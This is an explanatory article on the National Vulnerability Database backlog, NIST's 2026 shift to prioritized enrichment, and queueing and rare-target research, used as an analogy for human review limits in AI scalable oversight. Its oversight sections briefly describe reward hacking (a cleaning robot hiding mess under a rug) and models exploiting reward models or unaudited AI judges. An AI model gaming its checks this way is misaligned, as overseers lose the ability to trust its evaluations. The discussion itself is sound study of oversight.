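# Vulnerability database backlogs and the human verification bottleneck in scalable oversight

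## What are vulnerability databases, and what is scalable oversight?

A vulnerability database is a catalog of known security flaws in software and hardware. Each entry describes one flaw, and a complete entry also names the affected products and rates the flaw's severity. The best-known public example is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 2005. Companies and government agencies use it to work out which of their systems need fixing. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST counted about 300,000 unique users in the 30 days before April 7, 2026.

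Scalable oversight is a research problem in AI safety that concerns how to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly.

The two subjects developed separately, but in both, experts have to check results before anyone can safely rely on them, and the results arrive faster than the experts can check them. This is a verification bottleneck, where checking results, rather than producing them, limits how much people can rely on. The NVD has had one since February 2024, when a backlog of unprocessed records began to build up. Its history is a public, fairly well documented case of a problem that AI developers are now running into.

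### One flaw, from report to patch

React is a widely used software library for building websites. On November 29, 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in it to Meta through the company's bug bounty program, which takes reports of flaws from outsiders. The flaw let an attacker run code of their choosing on a server by sending it one specially built web request, without logging in. According to the timeline in React's announcement (React, 2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw on November 30. By December 1 there was a fix, which the React team tested with hosting companies and other open-source projects. On December 3 the team released the fix and made the flaw public, with a severity rating of 10.0 out of 10.

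Making it public meant issuing a CVE record. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a system that gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier (here CVE-2025-55182) so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The MITRE Corporation has maintained the system since 1999, with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MITRE issues some identifiers itself and authorizes vendors, research groups and others to issue the rest. These bodies are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. A CNA does the first round of human checking by deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability, and whether it describes one or several. It can reject a report, and a vendor who thinks a published record is wrong can have it marked as disputed. Meta was the CNA for the React flaw, so the company that had confirmed the flaw also wrote the public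 record.

The NVD copies new CVE records automatically, usually within an hour. The change log in NIST's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), the database's page for the flaw, shows that the record arrived late in the morning of December 3. NIST's analysts published their first analysis a little over two days later, on December 5, adding the type of weakness, a list of affected versions and labels for the reference links. That evening, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, with a deadline of December 26 for action. Four days later, CISA moved the deadline up to December 12.

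Most organizations learn about a flaw like this one from a scanner, a program that compares their installed software with lists of vulnerable versions. NIST's list for the React flaw included Next.js, a web framework that depends on React, from version 15.0.0 up to but not including 15.0.5, so a company running 15.0.3 would get an alert. Scanner makers can also write their own checks. One of them, Semgrep, published *Remote Code Execution Security Bug in React Server Components Patched* (2025) on the day of disclosure, with instructions for checking whether a project was exposed. A scanner that relied only on the NVD's version list could not flag the flaw until December 5.

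Patching is the last step, and whoever runs the software has to do it. The React team told users to upgrade immediately and not to rely on the temporary protections that hosting companies had put in place.

This was about as fast as the process gets. The flaw had the highest possible severity rating and affected a famous product, so several groups of experts set aside other work for it. A moderate flaw in an obscure product may get no vendor blog post or same-day scanner rule, in which case it matters much more whether an NVD analyst gets to it.

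### What enrichment adds

NIST calls the analyst's work enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists five steps, in this order:

1. The analyst reads the links in the CVE record, searches the web for anything else public, and tags each reference by kind, such as a patch or a vendor's advisory.
2. The analyst assigns a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. The React flaw got CWE-502, which covers programs that rebuild data objects from input they have no reason to trust.
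3. If nobody has yet supplied a severity score, the analyst works one out under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgments about the flaw into a number from 0 to 10.
4. The analyst writes an applicability statement in the format of the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme for products. The statement tells a machine exactly which products, versions and configurations have the flaw.
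5. A second experienced team member checks the result before it goes out.

Contractors do this work. The Inspector General estimated that severity scores and CPE statements together took 80% of the processing time, and that CPE statements took the larger share. Every product in a statement needs an exact name from a dictionary that NIST maintains, and analysts have to add missing names by hand. Vendors sometimes send in their own statements, but even large vendors struggle with the format, and analysts end up redoing the statements. CISA, which ran a parallel enrichment program, stopped producing CPE statements in December 2024, partly because they took so long.

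So the slowest step is also the one that scanners depend on most. Until a record has been through it, people can read the description in the database, but software has no NVD product list to match against. Users must then analyze the flaw themselves or pay someone else for the data. Since April 2026, many records have been expected to remain in this state, because NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every CVE and would prioritize those that meet certain criteria.

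### Where the idea of scalable oversight comes from

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Ideally, the robot's designers would train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt can do well by hiding the mess under the rug.

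The 2016 paper asks how to make good use of a "limited oversight budget". Its main proposal is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a reward) in which the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, though its performance on all of them counts. The system has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions they stop predicting it. In one version, the system can request a careful evaluation when it would learn the most from one. In another, attempts are chosen for evaluation at random. As a first experiment, the paper suggests giving the reward on a random 10% of attempts and testing whether the system still learns nearly as quickly.

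In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. They wanted supervision that keeps working after models reach roughly human level. They cited the 2016 paper for the idea, although its section on oversight is mostly about people having too little time to supervise.

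Both meanings are in current use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, which is the 2022 problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) addresses the 2016 problem. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it.

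### Where people do the checking

Human judgment enters the building and use of an AI system at three main points.

The earliest is training, where people label outputs as good or bad, or say which of two they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then grades far more outputs than people could, so a labeling mistake spreads. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the reward model learns what people approve of, and that a system can exploit the gap between that and what is actually good.

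People also audit AI judges, the models that developers use to grade, screen or check the output of other models. A judge lets limited human attention cover more cases, much as the question "any visible dirt?" did for the cleaning robot. As with that question, someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with careful human ones on at least a sample of cases. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an unaudited judge may have hidden biases and that a more powerful model may learn to exploit it.

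Oversight also includes reviewing finished work, such as a code change or the write-up of an experiment, before anyone builds on it. The pressure on reviewers is easiest to see here at the moment. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as its model Claude writes it. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

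NVD enrichment is closest to this last kind of checking, because the analyst works on someone else's finished report. The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Vulnerability databases | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Report of a flaw, published as a CVE record | AI output, such as an answer, a code change or an experiment |
| Enrichment by an analyst | Verification by a person or an AI judge |
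| Severity score | Rating, such as a training label or a judge's grade |
| Backlog of unenriched records | Output that nobody has reviewed |

### Too little time, or too little ability

Reviewers can fail because they have too little time to check the work properly, or because they lack the expertise to judge it even with unlimited time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes supervision as hard to scale when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review, or works outside the reviewer's expertise. People often confuse these two problems, which call for different remedies.

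Suppose reviewers check a randomly chosen share *f* of all output and recognize a share *d* of the bad items they check. They catch *f* × *d* of all bad items. A team that checks 10% of items and recognizes 90% of the bad ones it sees catches 9%, and so does a team that checks everything but recognizes only 9% of the bad items. The first team knows it has a problem, because it can count the items it hasn't checked and use its sample to estimate how many of them are bad. The second team has an empty queue and will probably report that all is well. Hiring more reviewers of the same skill raises *f* but not *d*.

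The experiment by Bowman and colleagues happens to test each shortage. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that draws on specialist subjects, so they mostly lacked knowledge. In the other, QuALITY, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They lacked time on this task, since earlier readers without the limit had scored about 94% as a team. Participants worked both alone and with a chatbot that often made mistakes.

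With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the story. The average gap between participants' stated confidence and their actual accuracy fell from 17 percentage points to 7 on the story, but doubled from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. The participants' notes suggest that people who lacked time to read the story could ask for a quotation and look it up, while those who lacked the knowledge for the exam often had no way to check a confident claim and sometimes accepted a false one. This is thin evidence, because only four people were left per task after the researchers excluded a fifth person who did too well unaided, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers do not. Still, it fits the general view that lack of time is the easier problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement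 Learning from Human Feedback* describes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and people's errors in judging superhuman systems as very difficult to model.

The two shortages interact, because a reviewer in enough of a hurry also ends up with a low *d*. The QuALITY readers were able to understand a short story, but the five-minute limit still cut their accuracy to about half that of careful readers.

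Database backlogs are mainly evidence of the shortage of time. The Inspector General found that NVD analysts could generally keep up before 2024. In 2025 they enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. The volume has kept growing, with new CVEs for 2026 passing 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Jericho, who has collected vulnerabilities since 1993, writes in *VDB Woes* (2026) that the two biggest hurdles for any such database are the time needed for analysis, which depends on team size, and the fact that the work never ends and keeps getting more time-consuming.

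Skill matters too, though. Jericho also describes source material full of errors and gaps, ranging from one-line demonstrations of an attack to 40-page academic papers on cryptography. Analysts must spot everything from a typo to an entirely false report, and he writes that people who can do that almost never want to work on a vulnerability database. This is a kind of skill shortage, but a database could ease it with better pay and training, since people with the ability exist. The harder case in AI oversight is when nobody has the ability to check the work.

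## How did the National Vulnerability Database fall behind?

NIST depends almost entirely on a single contractor for enrichment. It had awarded the work under an authority that covers only small businesses, so when a larger company bought the contractor in January 2021, the contractor became ineligible for the next contract. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, which investigated the backlog from June 2025 to April 2026, found that NIST's managers knew of the problem by July 2022. They had until February 2024 to bring in another firm.

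The database was also about to lose funding from CISA, which had been paying part of its costs through a yearly agreement. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the total, and nothing for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. The Inspector General writes that the head of the division running the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities in the laboratory, but NIST disputes this.

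The contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment practically stopped. NIST's leaders took more than a month to move money to a new contract. They awarded it in May, and the new team didn't finish training until November. So for most of 2024, the NVD had either hardly any analysts or a team still learning the job.

On April 12, 2024, more than 50 cybersecurity professionals sent an open letter asking Congress and the Secretary of Commerce to investigate NIST's silence about what had gone wrong. The organizer later said that neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered. In a notice dated April 25 on its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST attributed the backlog to "a variety of factors", including the growth of software and "a change in interagency support", which presumably meant the CISA money. It did not mention the lapsed contract. In May, the CVE program caused a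 further interruption by switching to a new record format that NIST's systems could not process for six days.

### The September deadline

On May 29, 2024, NIST announced the new contract and said it expected to clear the backlog by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. The Inspector General found no internal plan for doing so. To meet that date, a team still in training would have had to exceed NIST's highest monthly output. Managers also gave analysts other work, such as answering emails and supporting a separate NIST program.

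The backlog was about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024. In November 2024 NIST conceded that its estimate of when it would clear the backlog had been "optimistic", but it did not announce a new date. It said it had a full team and was dealing with all new CVEs as they came in, and it blamed the remaining delay on data from outside organizations, which arrived in a format it could not import efficiently. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000 records, and NIST's last public update on it was more than nine months old.

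The Inspector General traces much of this to the lack of a strategic plan. No law specifies how NIST should run the NVD or how fast it should work, so NIST had to set its own priorities when it could not perform all its duties. Its managers had no document setting these priorities, and they started writing one only after the evaluators asked to see it. They had a process for handling urgent flaws first, but it set no time limit, and analysts were late with about a third of the flaws that attackers were already using.

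### Two agencies doing the same work

In May 2024, while NIST was waiting for its new analysts, CISA started its own enrichment program, Vulnrichment. Like NIST's analysts, CISA's assign severity scores and weakness types and add references. They also apply Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that outputs an action instead of a score. They wrote product lists as well until December 2024. CISA invited NIST to collaborate on the program and to issue a joint statement about it, but NIST did neither.

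CISA's data should have helped NIST shrink the backlog quickly, but two features of NIST's internal system got in the way. Analysts had to complete every field before they could publish an enriched record, and the system could not show who had supplied each field. CISA's data would therefore have looked like the work of an NVD analyst, so NIST refused to use it to fill the gaps until it had finished changing the system in March 2025. The Inspector General criticized this refusal because both are federal agencies working from the same public information.

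According to NIST's notices, the NVD's pages displayed CISA's severity scores and weakness types, credited to CISA, from July 3, 2024. This fits the earlier account if the public website could label CISA's data but the analysts' own tool could not. In that case, users saw the data, but it saved the analysts no work.

Wanting to show where data came from is reasonable, especially for a database whose users value its independence. The rule about complete fields is harder to defend. If an analyst had finished a record's product list but not its severity score, a company's scanner could not get the list from NIST. After December 2024, it could not get one from CISA either.

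The two agencies, which used the same contractor, also duplicated each other's work. The Inspector General counted at least 21,000 cases between May 2024 and December 2025 in which both did the same task, such as scoring, on the same flaw. This duplication cost NIST about $200,000. NVD analysts tried to skip whatever CISA had already done, but CISA sometimes published its results while an NVD analyst was partway through the record.

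More of the avoidable work was in scoring. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the participants in the CVE program were supplying severity scores with their records, and CISA scored the records that arrived without them. NIST had traditionally worked out its own score anyway. In June 2025 it decided to score only flaws that nobody else had scored, but it never wrote this into policy, and in December the evaluators still found analysts producing second scores. NIST officials defended the practice by saying that vendors may be biased about their own products. The Inspector General replied that NIST had offered no evidence of such bias, and estimated that cutting back on scoring would free about $800,000 over two years.

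### What users were told, and what they thought

From at least March to July 2025, the NVD's public dashboard showed wrong figures for how many records had come in and how many were being analyzed. This made it hard for outsiders to judge the size of the backlog, especially since NIST had also stopped issuing updates about it.

The Inspector General surveyed the people who signed the open letter. Of those who replied, 90% were dissatisfied with how often NIST reported on the backlog, and 75% said they relied less on the NVD than before. Yet 80% agreed that the NVD provides enrichment data they cannot get elsewhere.

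This is a narrow sample of people who had already complained in public, so they were almost certain to be dissatisfied. Only a little over 50 people signed, and the Inspector General does not say how many answered; if 20 did, 75% is 15 people. As specialists, they probably also have better access to paid alternatives than a small company or a town council does, so reliance may have fallen less among ordinary users. The 80% figure is more informative because the respondents had good reason to be harsh.

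### The decision of April 2026

The Inspector General sent NIST a draft of the report on April 2, 2026. On April 15, NIST announced that it would no longer try to enrich everything. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, explained the change that day at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes him on the growth in reports: "this is just something we can't keep up with."

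NIST now gives priority to CVEs in three categories:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have used. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day of their addition to the catalog.
- flaws in software that the federal government uses.
- flaws in critical software, as an executive order of 2021 defines it. The definition covers software that runs with special privileges, has direct access to networks or computing resources, or controls access to data.

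The third category is wide. It includes operating systems, login and identity systems, and the software that runs virtual machines, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

NIST changed three other practices at the same time. It stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the body that issued the CVE had already supplied one, though analysts may still intervene if that score looks clearly wrong. It stopped reanalyzing every record edited after enrichment, and now reanalyzes one only when it learns of a change that materially affects its data. It also moved every backlogged record from before March 1, 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, to be enriched later "as resources allow".

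NIST uses several names for the CVEs it does not plan to enrich immediately. Booth and the original announcement both used "Not Scheduled". Two days later, NIST revised the announcement to describe CVEs outside the three categories as "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST's official list of labels, *Vulnerability Status*, still uses "Not Scheduled", and programs that fetch the data automatically receive the older label "Deferred".

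The Inspector General counts a record as part of the backlog if it is awaiting or undergoing analysis. A record that NIST has marked "Not Scheduled" is neither, so under that definition most of the old backlog disappeared in April 2026 without an analyst having looked at it. A fall in the backlog since then is therefore no evidence that NIST is catching up. NIST does at least show the label publicly on each record, which is more honest than leaving the record in a queue that nobody expects to clear.

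NIST acknowledged that its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws, and invited users to email requests for enrichment, a separate score or a fresh analysis. Staff review these requests and schedule the work if they have time. This helps companies that already suspect a particular record is important, but does much less for those that were relying on enrichment to tell which records are important.

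*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) examines how the policy worked between April 15 and June 15. Organizations in the CVE program published 13,441 valid CVEs during that period. NIST prioritized 8,342 of them (62%) and analyzed 6,759, about half of all new records. Another 1,583 met NIST's own criteria but were still waiting. Bos writes for a company that sells enriched vulnerability data and so gains from any gap in NIST's coverage, but others can check the counts against public records. The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under two in June. Bos warns against reading much into this drop, because the median includes only records that have been analyzed, and the slowest ones had not yet been counted.

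Only about a fifth of the new CVEs received a severity score from NIST. Most of the rest presumably had one from whoever issued the record, which is the policy's aim. However, some rules had not been updated to match. Bos points out that FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, tells providers to use NIST's score.

### NIST's objections

NIST replied to the Inspector General's draft report on April 23. It accepted all six recommendations, but its lawyers objected that the report left out facts and used language that cast doubt on NIST's intentions.

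The lawyers relied mainly on NIST's legal duties. A federal statute requires NIST to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software, and the lawyers argued that other laws require it to publish standardized vulnerability data, including product lists. They considered it unfair to compare NIST with CISA, which they said could drop product lists because it had no such duty. They added that if the two agencies were doing the same work, CISA had started duplicating NIST's.

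The Inspector General replied that the statutes do not mention the NVD by name and generally do not say how NIST must run it. NIST's technical staff had already conceded much of the point in separate comments on the same draft. They suggested that the duty to assign severity metrics "may not require independent, duplicative calculation" for every flaw, and agreed that the old approach was no longer sustainable. By then NIST had announced that it was dropping the practice. The legal argument explains why NIST was slow to give up second scores but hardly shows that NIST was right to keep them.

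The lawyers' objection about money is stronger. They noted that NIST's total laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million between fiscal 2023 and 2024. They also said that the division running the NVD had asked for more resources and received one-time sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Unless those requests came after the lapse, this contradicts the account that the division chief would not ask. Neither side published the correspondence that would settle the question. Either way, the NVD was short of money, since even by NIST's figures the 2024 payment replaced only about 60% of what CISA had stopped paying.

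NIST's lawyers also complained that the report ignored the timing. They wrote that the contract lapsed just as AI was coming into wide use and the number of known flaws was rising quickly, and cited a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. The rising volume made recovery harder, but it doesn't explain why enrichment stopped almost overnight in February 2024, because rising volume lengthens a queue gradually.

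Michael Daniel, who heads the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, argues instead in The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* that CISA should take over the NVD, because running a permanent operational service fits CISA's mission better and NIST is badly short of resources. That would end the duplication, but it would also give the NVD to the agency that withdrew half of the database's funding and gave up on product lists.

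### More than 100,000 CVEs

There were roughly 40,000 new CVEs in 2024 and 48,185 in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). Forecasters expected another record in 2026, but nearly all of their forecasts were far too low. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted about 50,000, and by mid-year it had raised that to about 66,000. The Inspector General projected more than 60,000 in May. Even one of the highest forecasts, by Cisco engineer Jerry Gamblin, was only 70,135.

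The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the totals, had 97,664 the next morning. That difference is small compared with the growth, most of which came late in the year. Google's security researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (cited in Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had 57,883 for the first eight months. If that count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, about 40,000 more CVEs appeared in the following eleven weeks, roughly as many as in all of 2024.

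AI tools that search code for flaws account for much of the rise in CVEs, but some of it comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have both expanded their cataloging and filed records for old flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that issuing bodies have been clearing their backlogs and that many open-source projects are getting serious attention for the first time. More organizations can also now issue CVEs. The software people use therefore did not become twice as dangerous in a year, but a record of an old flaw takes NIST's analysts as much work to enrich as a record of a new one.

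In August 2026 NIST published a request for information on how to modernize the NVD, with responses due by October 13. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, by Harold Booth and Jon Boyens, describes the request's seven topics, which range from how organizations handle vulnerabilities to what the NVD should become. It also says that NIST has begun work on V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, and on a revision of the product-naming scheme that takes up so much of the analysts' time. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST also asks whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment increasingly shaped by AI.

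The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, and the Software Safety Institute sent a joint reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. In it, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management, and propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system, of which the NVD is only one part. CISA had meanwhile set out a framework in September for improving the data in CVE records, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. Better records at the source would leave NIST's analysts with less to fix.

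### Mismanagement or volume

The Inspector General blames management for the backlog, and NIST points to volume and money. The yearly figures allow a rough test.

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, which Bos puts at 130% more than the year before. That implies about 18,000 in 2024, when some 40,000 CVEs arrived, so the analysts fell about 22,000 behind that year. In 2025, with a full team, they fell only about 6,000 further behind. The two shortfalls add up to 28,000, close to the backlog of just over 27,000 that the Inspector General found at the end of 2025. Most of that backlog therefore dates from 2024, the year of the lapse.

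NIST's failure to have a new contract in place on time accounts for somewhere between half and all of the 2024 shortfall, depending on how soon it could have reached its 2025 rate. Its output in 2025 was 45% above its previous best of about 29,000 records a year. A full team working at the earlier rate in 2024 would still have ended the year 11,000 records short, while at the 2025 rate it would have had no shortfall. CISA's decision to stop paying was partly to blame for the lapse, but NIST had known about the contractor for a year and a half.

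The other faults cost less. Duplicated work and unnecessary scoring together cost perhaps half a million dollars a year, in a program that had about $7.6 million in 2023. Saving that much would have helped in 2025, when the gap was small.

They would make little difference now. If NIST enriches as many records in 2026 as it did in 2025, the year's shortfall will be well over 60,000, more than twice the backlog that had built up over the previous two years. At that pace, enriching the CVEs of 2026 alone would take well over two years. The Inspector General had warned that even if NIST cleared its backlog at once, a new one would soon form. Good management could have prevented most of the damage of 2024 and given the NVD two more years to prepare for the volume of 2026.

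## What does overload do to a queue and to its reviewers?

Queueing theory explains why the NVD fell behind so quickly and could not easily catch up. It applies equally to any team that checks work as it arrives, including people who review AI-written code.

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of items that arrive per month. The service rate, μ, is the number the team can finish in a month if it always has work to do. Utilization, ρ, is λ/μ. When ρ is below 1, it is also the fraction of time the team is busy, according to the lecture notes *Stochastic Performance Modelling*.

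Little's law connects the size of a queue to the delay. The average number of items in a system, L, equals the arrival rate times the average time W that each item spends there:

L = λ × W

In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, John Little illustrates this with a supermarket open from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. If, say, 100 customers arrive per hour and stay half an hour on average, the store holds an average of 50. The order in which they reach the checkout doesn't affect this average.

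The law lets outsiders estimate a delay from counts. By Bos's counts, about 137 priority CVEs a day reached NIST between April 15 and June 15, 2026, and 1,583 were still waiting at the end of that period. If the queue was stable, the average wait was about 12 days, although the median wait for records analyzed in June was under two days. These figures can both be right if NIST dealt with most priority records almost immediately and left the rest for weeks. The queue may instead have been growing, in which case the law gives only a rough estimate.

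### Why delay climbs before a team is full

A team that can finish 100 records a week and receives an average of 95 can still fall behind, because records arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. In a quiet week the analysts run out of work, and they cannot save the idle hours for the next burst.

Kingman's formula approximates the resulting wait for a single reviewer:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × variability × average time per item

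With typical variability (a value of 1), an item waits as long as it takes to process one item when utilization is 50%. The wait is four times that at 80% utilization, nine times at 90%, nineteen times at 95% and ninety-nine times at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. Waits are shorter when several reviewers share one queue, but they still rise steeply as utilization approaches 100%.

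When items arrive exactly as fast as they can be processed, the average queue grows without limit unless arrivals and processing times are perfectly regular. When items arrive faster than that, the queue grows even if both are regular. For example, if an item arrives every two minutes and takes three minutes to process, each item waits a minute longer than the one before it. The delay depends on how long the overload has lasted, so there is no longer a typical delay.

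The NVD was in this state in 2025, when about 4,000 CVEs arrived each month and analysts enriched about 3,500, for a utilization of around 1.15. The backlog held more than 27,000 records at the end of the year, so a new CVE would have waited nearly eight months if NIST had worked in order of arrival.

By August 2026 the gap was much wider. Greig reports that Google counted 10,740 disclosures that month, about three times what NIST's team had enriched in an average month of 2025. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover exactly the same records. CISA separately counted more than 67,000 new CVEs by late September, or well over 7,000 a month, which is still more than double the team's 2025 pace.

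### Why a backlog is slow to clear

A backlog shrinks only when a team processes more records than arrive. The Inspector General calculated that NIST had to process about 6,200 records a month to clear its 13,000-record backlog between June and September 2024. Of those, 3,250 would have come from the backlog, which implies about 2,950 new arrivals a month. The Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed around 5,300 a month. Through the end of 2025, NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

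The table shows how long the same backlog would have taken to clear at different speeds, if arrivals had stayed at 2,950 a month.

| Records processed per month | Left over for the backlog | Months to clear 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,200 (needed for the deadline) | 3,250 | 4 |
| 5,300 (full team, no other duties) | 2,350 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 (never exceeded) | 2,050 | 6.3 |
| 3,500 (average for 2025) | 550 | 24 |

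So a full team without other duties would have missed the September deadline by only about six weeks. A team working at the 2025 average has two thirds of that capacity but needs more than four times as long.

This is also why new staff take a long time to reduce a backlog. At the end of 2025, a team about 15% larger would have stopped the backlog from growing but not reduced it. If NIST had instead hired 50% more analysts and trained them for six months, about as long as the team that started in May 2024 needed, the backlog would have reached 30,000 records during the training. The larger team could then have removed about 1,250 records a month and cleared the backlog in two years. Even this estimate assumes that training takes no time from the existing analysts and that arrivals stay level, which they did not.

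Overload also creates extra work for reviewers. Some of the emails NIST's analysts had to answer presumably came from users asking where their records were.

### What priority rules can do

A team that can't finish everything can still choose the order in which it reviews items. Under a strict priority rule, a reviewer always takes the next item from the highest-priority class with items waiting.

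The lecture notes *The M/M/1 system with priorities* analyze a queue with two classes of job that take equally long on average. Let ρ₁ be the utilization due to urgent jobs and ρ₂ the utilization due to ordinary ones. In the simplest case, where an urgent job interrupts whatever is in progress, the average times from arrival to completion are:

- urgent jobs: (1/μ) / (1 − ρ₁)
- ordinary jobs: (1/μ) / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

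Ordinary jobs do not appear in the formula for urgent ones, so urgent jobs move as fast as if nothing else were waiting. The formula for ordinary jobs goes to infinity as ρ₁ + ρ₂ approaches 1. Beyond that point, urgent jobs are still quick as long as ρ₁ stays well below 1, but ordinary jobs get only the remaining capacity and their queue keeps growing. If urgent jobs alone fill the team's time, the team never reaches the ordinary ones, which engineers call starvation.

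Between February 2024 and December 2025, 226 flaws entered CISA's KEV catalog before NIST had analyzed them, or about ten a month. NIST was late with a third of them, by the Inspector General's standard of one weekday, although so few flaws should be safe from overload. Some of the late ones probably came in the months when enrichment had almost stopped. But a team that is functioning and gets through thousands of records a month can finish ten on time if someone sets a deadline, as NIST now has.

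In the two months that Bos examined, 62% of new CVEs fell within NIST's wider priority categories, and the other 38% got no analysis. If 62% is typical, about 6,700 of the CVEs in Google's August count qualified for priority, well above what NIST had managed in any month by the end of 2025. The priority categories would then be overloaded too, and NIST would have to rank the records within them.

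Priority also creates no capacity. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, sets out Kleinrock's conservation theorem, which covers stable queues where reviewers finish whatever they have started:

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + … = ρR/(1 − ρ)

Here W₁, W₂ and so on are the average waits of the classes, and R is the average time left on the item in progress when a new one arrives. The right-hand side does not depend on which class goes first, so shortening the wait for one class lengthens it for another, in proportion to the work each brings.

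A team can still lower the average wait per item by doing short jobs first. Virtamo gives the example of people at a copying machine who let someone with a single page go ahead. Managers who judge a team by its average delay encourage it to leave the hard items until last, and in security or AI oversight some of those items will be dangerous.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

Reviewers can also get through a queue faster by spending less time on each item. In May 2025, NIST raised its target processing rate and cut the time it expected analysts to spend on each record. The Inspector General reports how many records the team processed afterward, but not whether those records contained more mistakes.

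Psychologists have found that *d*, the share of bad items that reviewers recognize when they check them, also depends on how often reviewers encounter bad items.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

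The same thing seems to happen to specialists at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. They added the mammograms slowly enough that the share of cancers in the radiologists' daily work rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

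In the laboratory, unlike the clinic, the radiologists also knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic and so missed less there. That is reasonable, though people also tend to be careful when they know someone is testing them.

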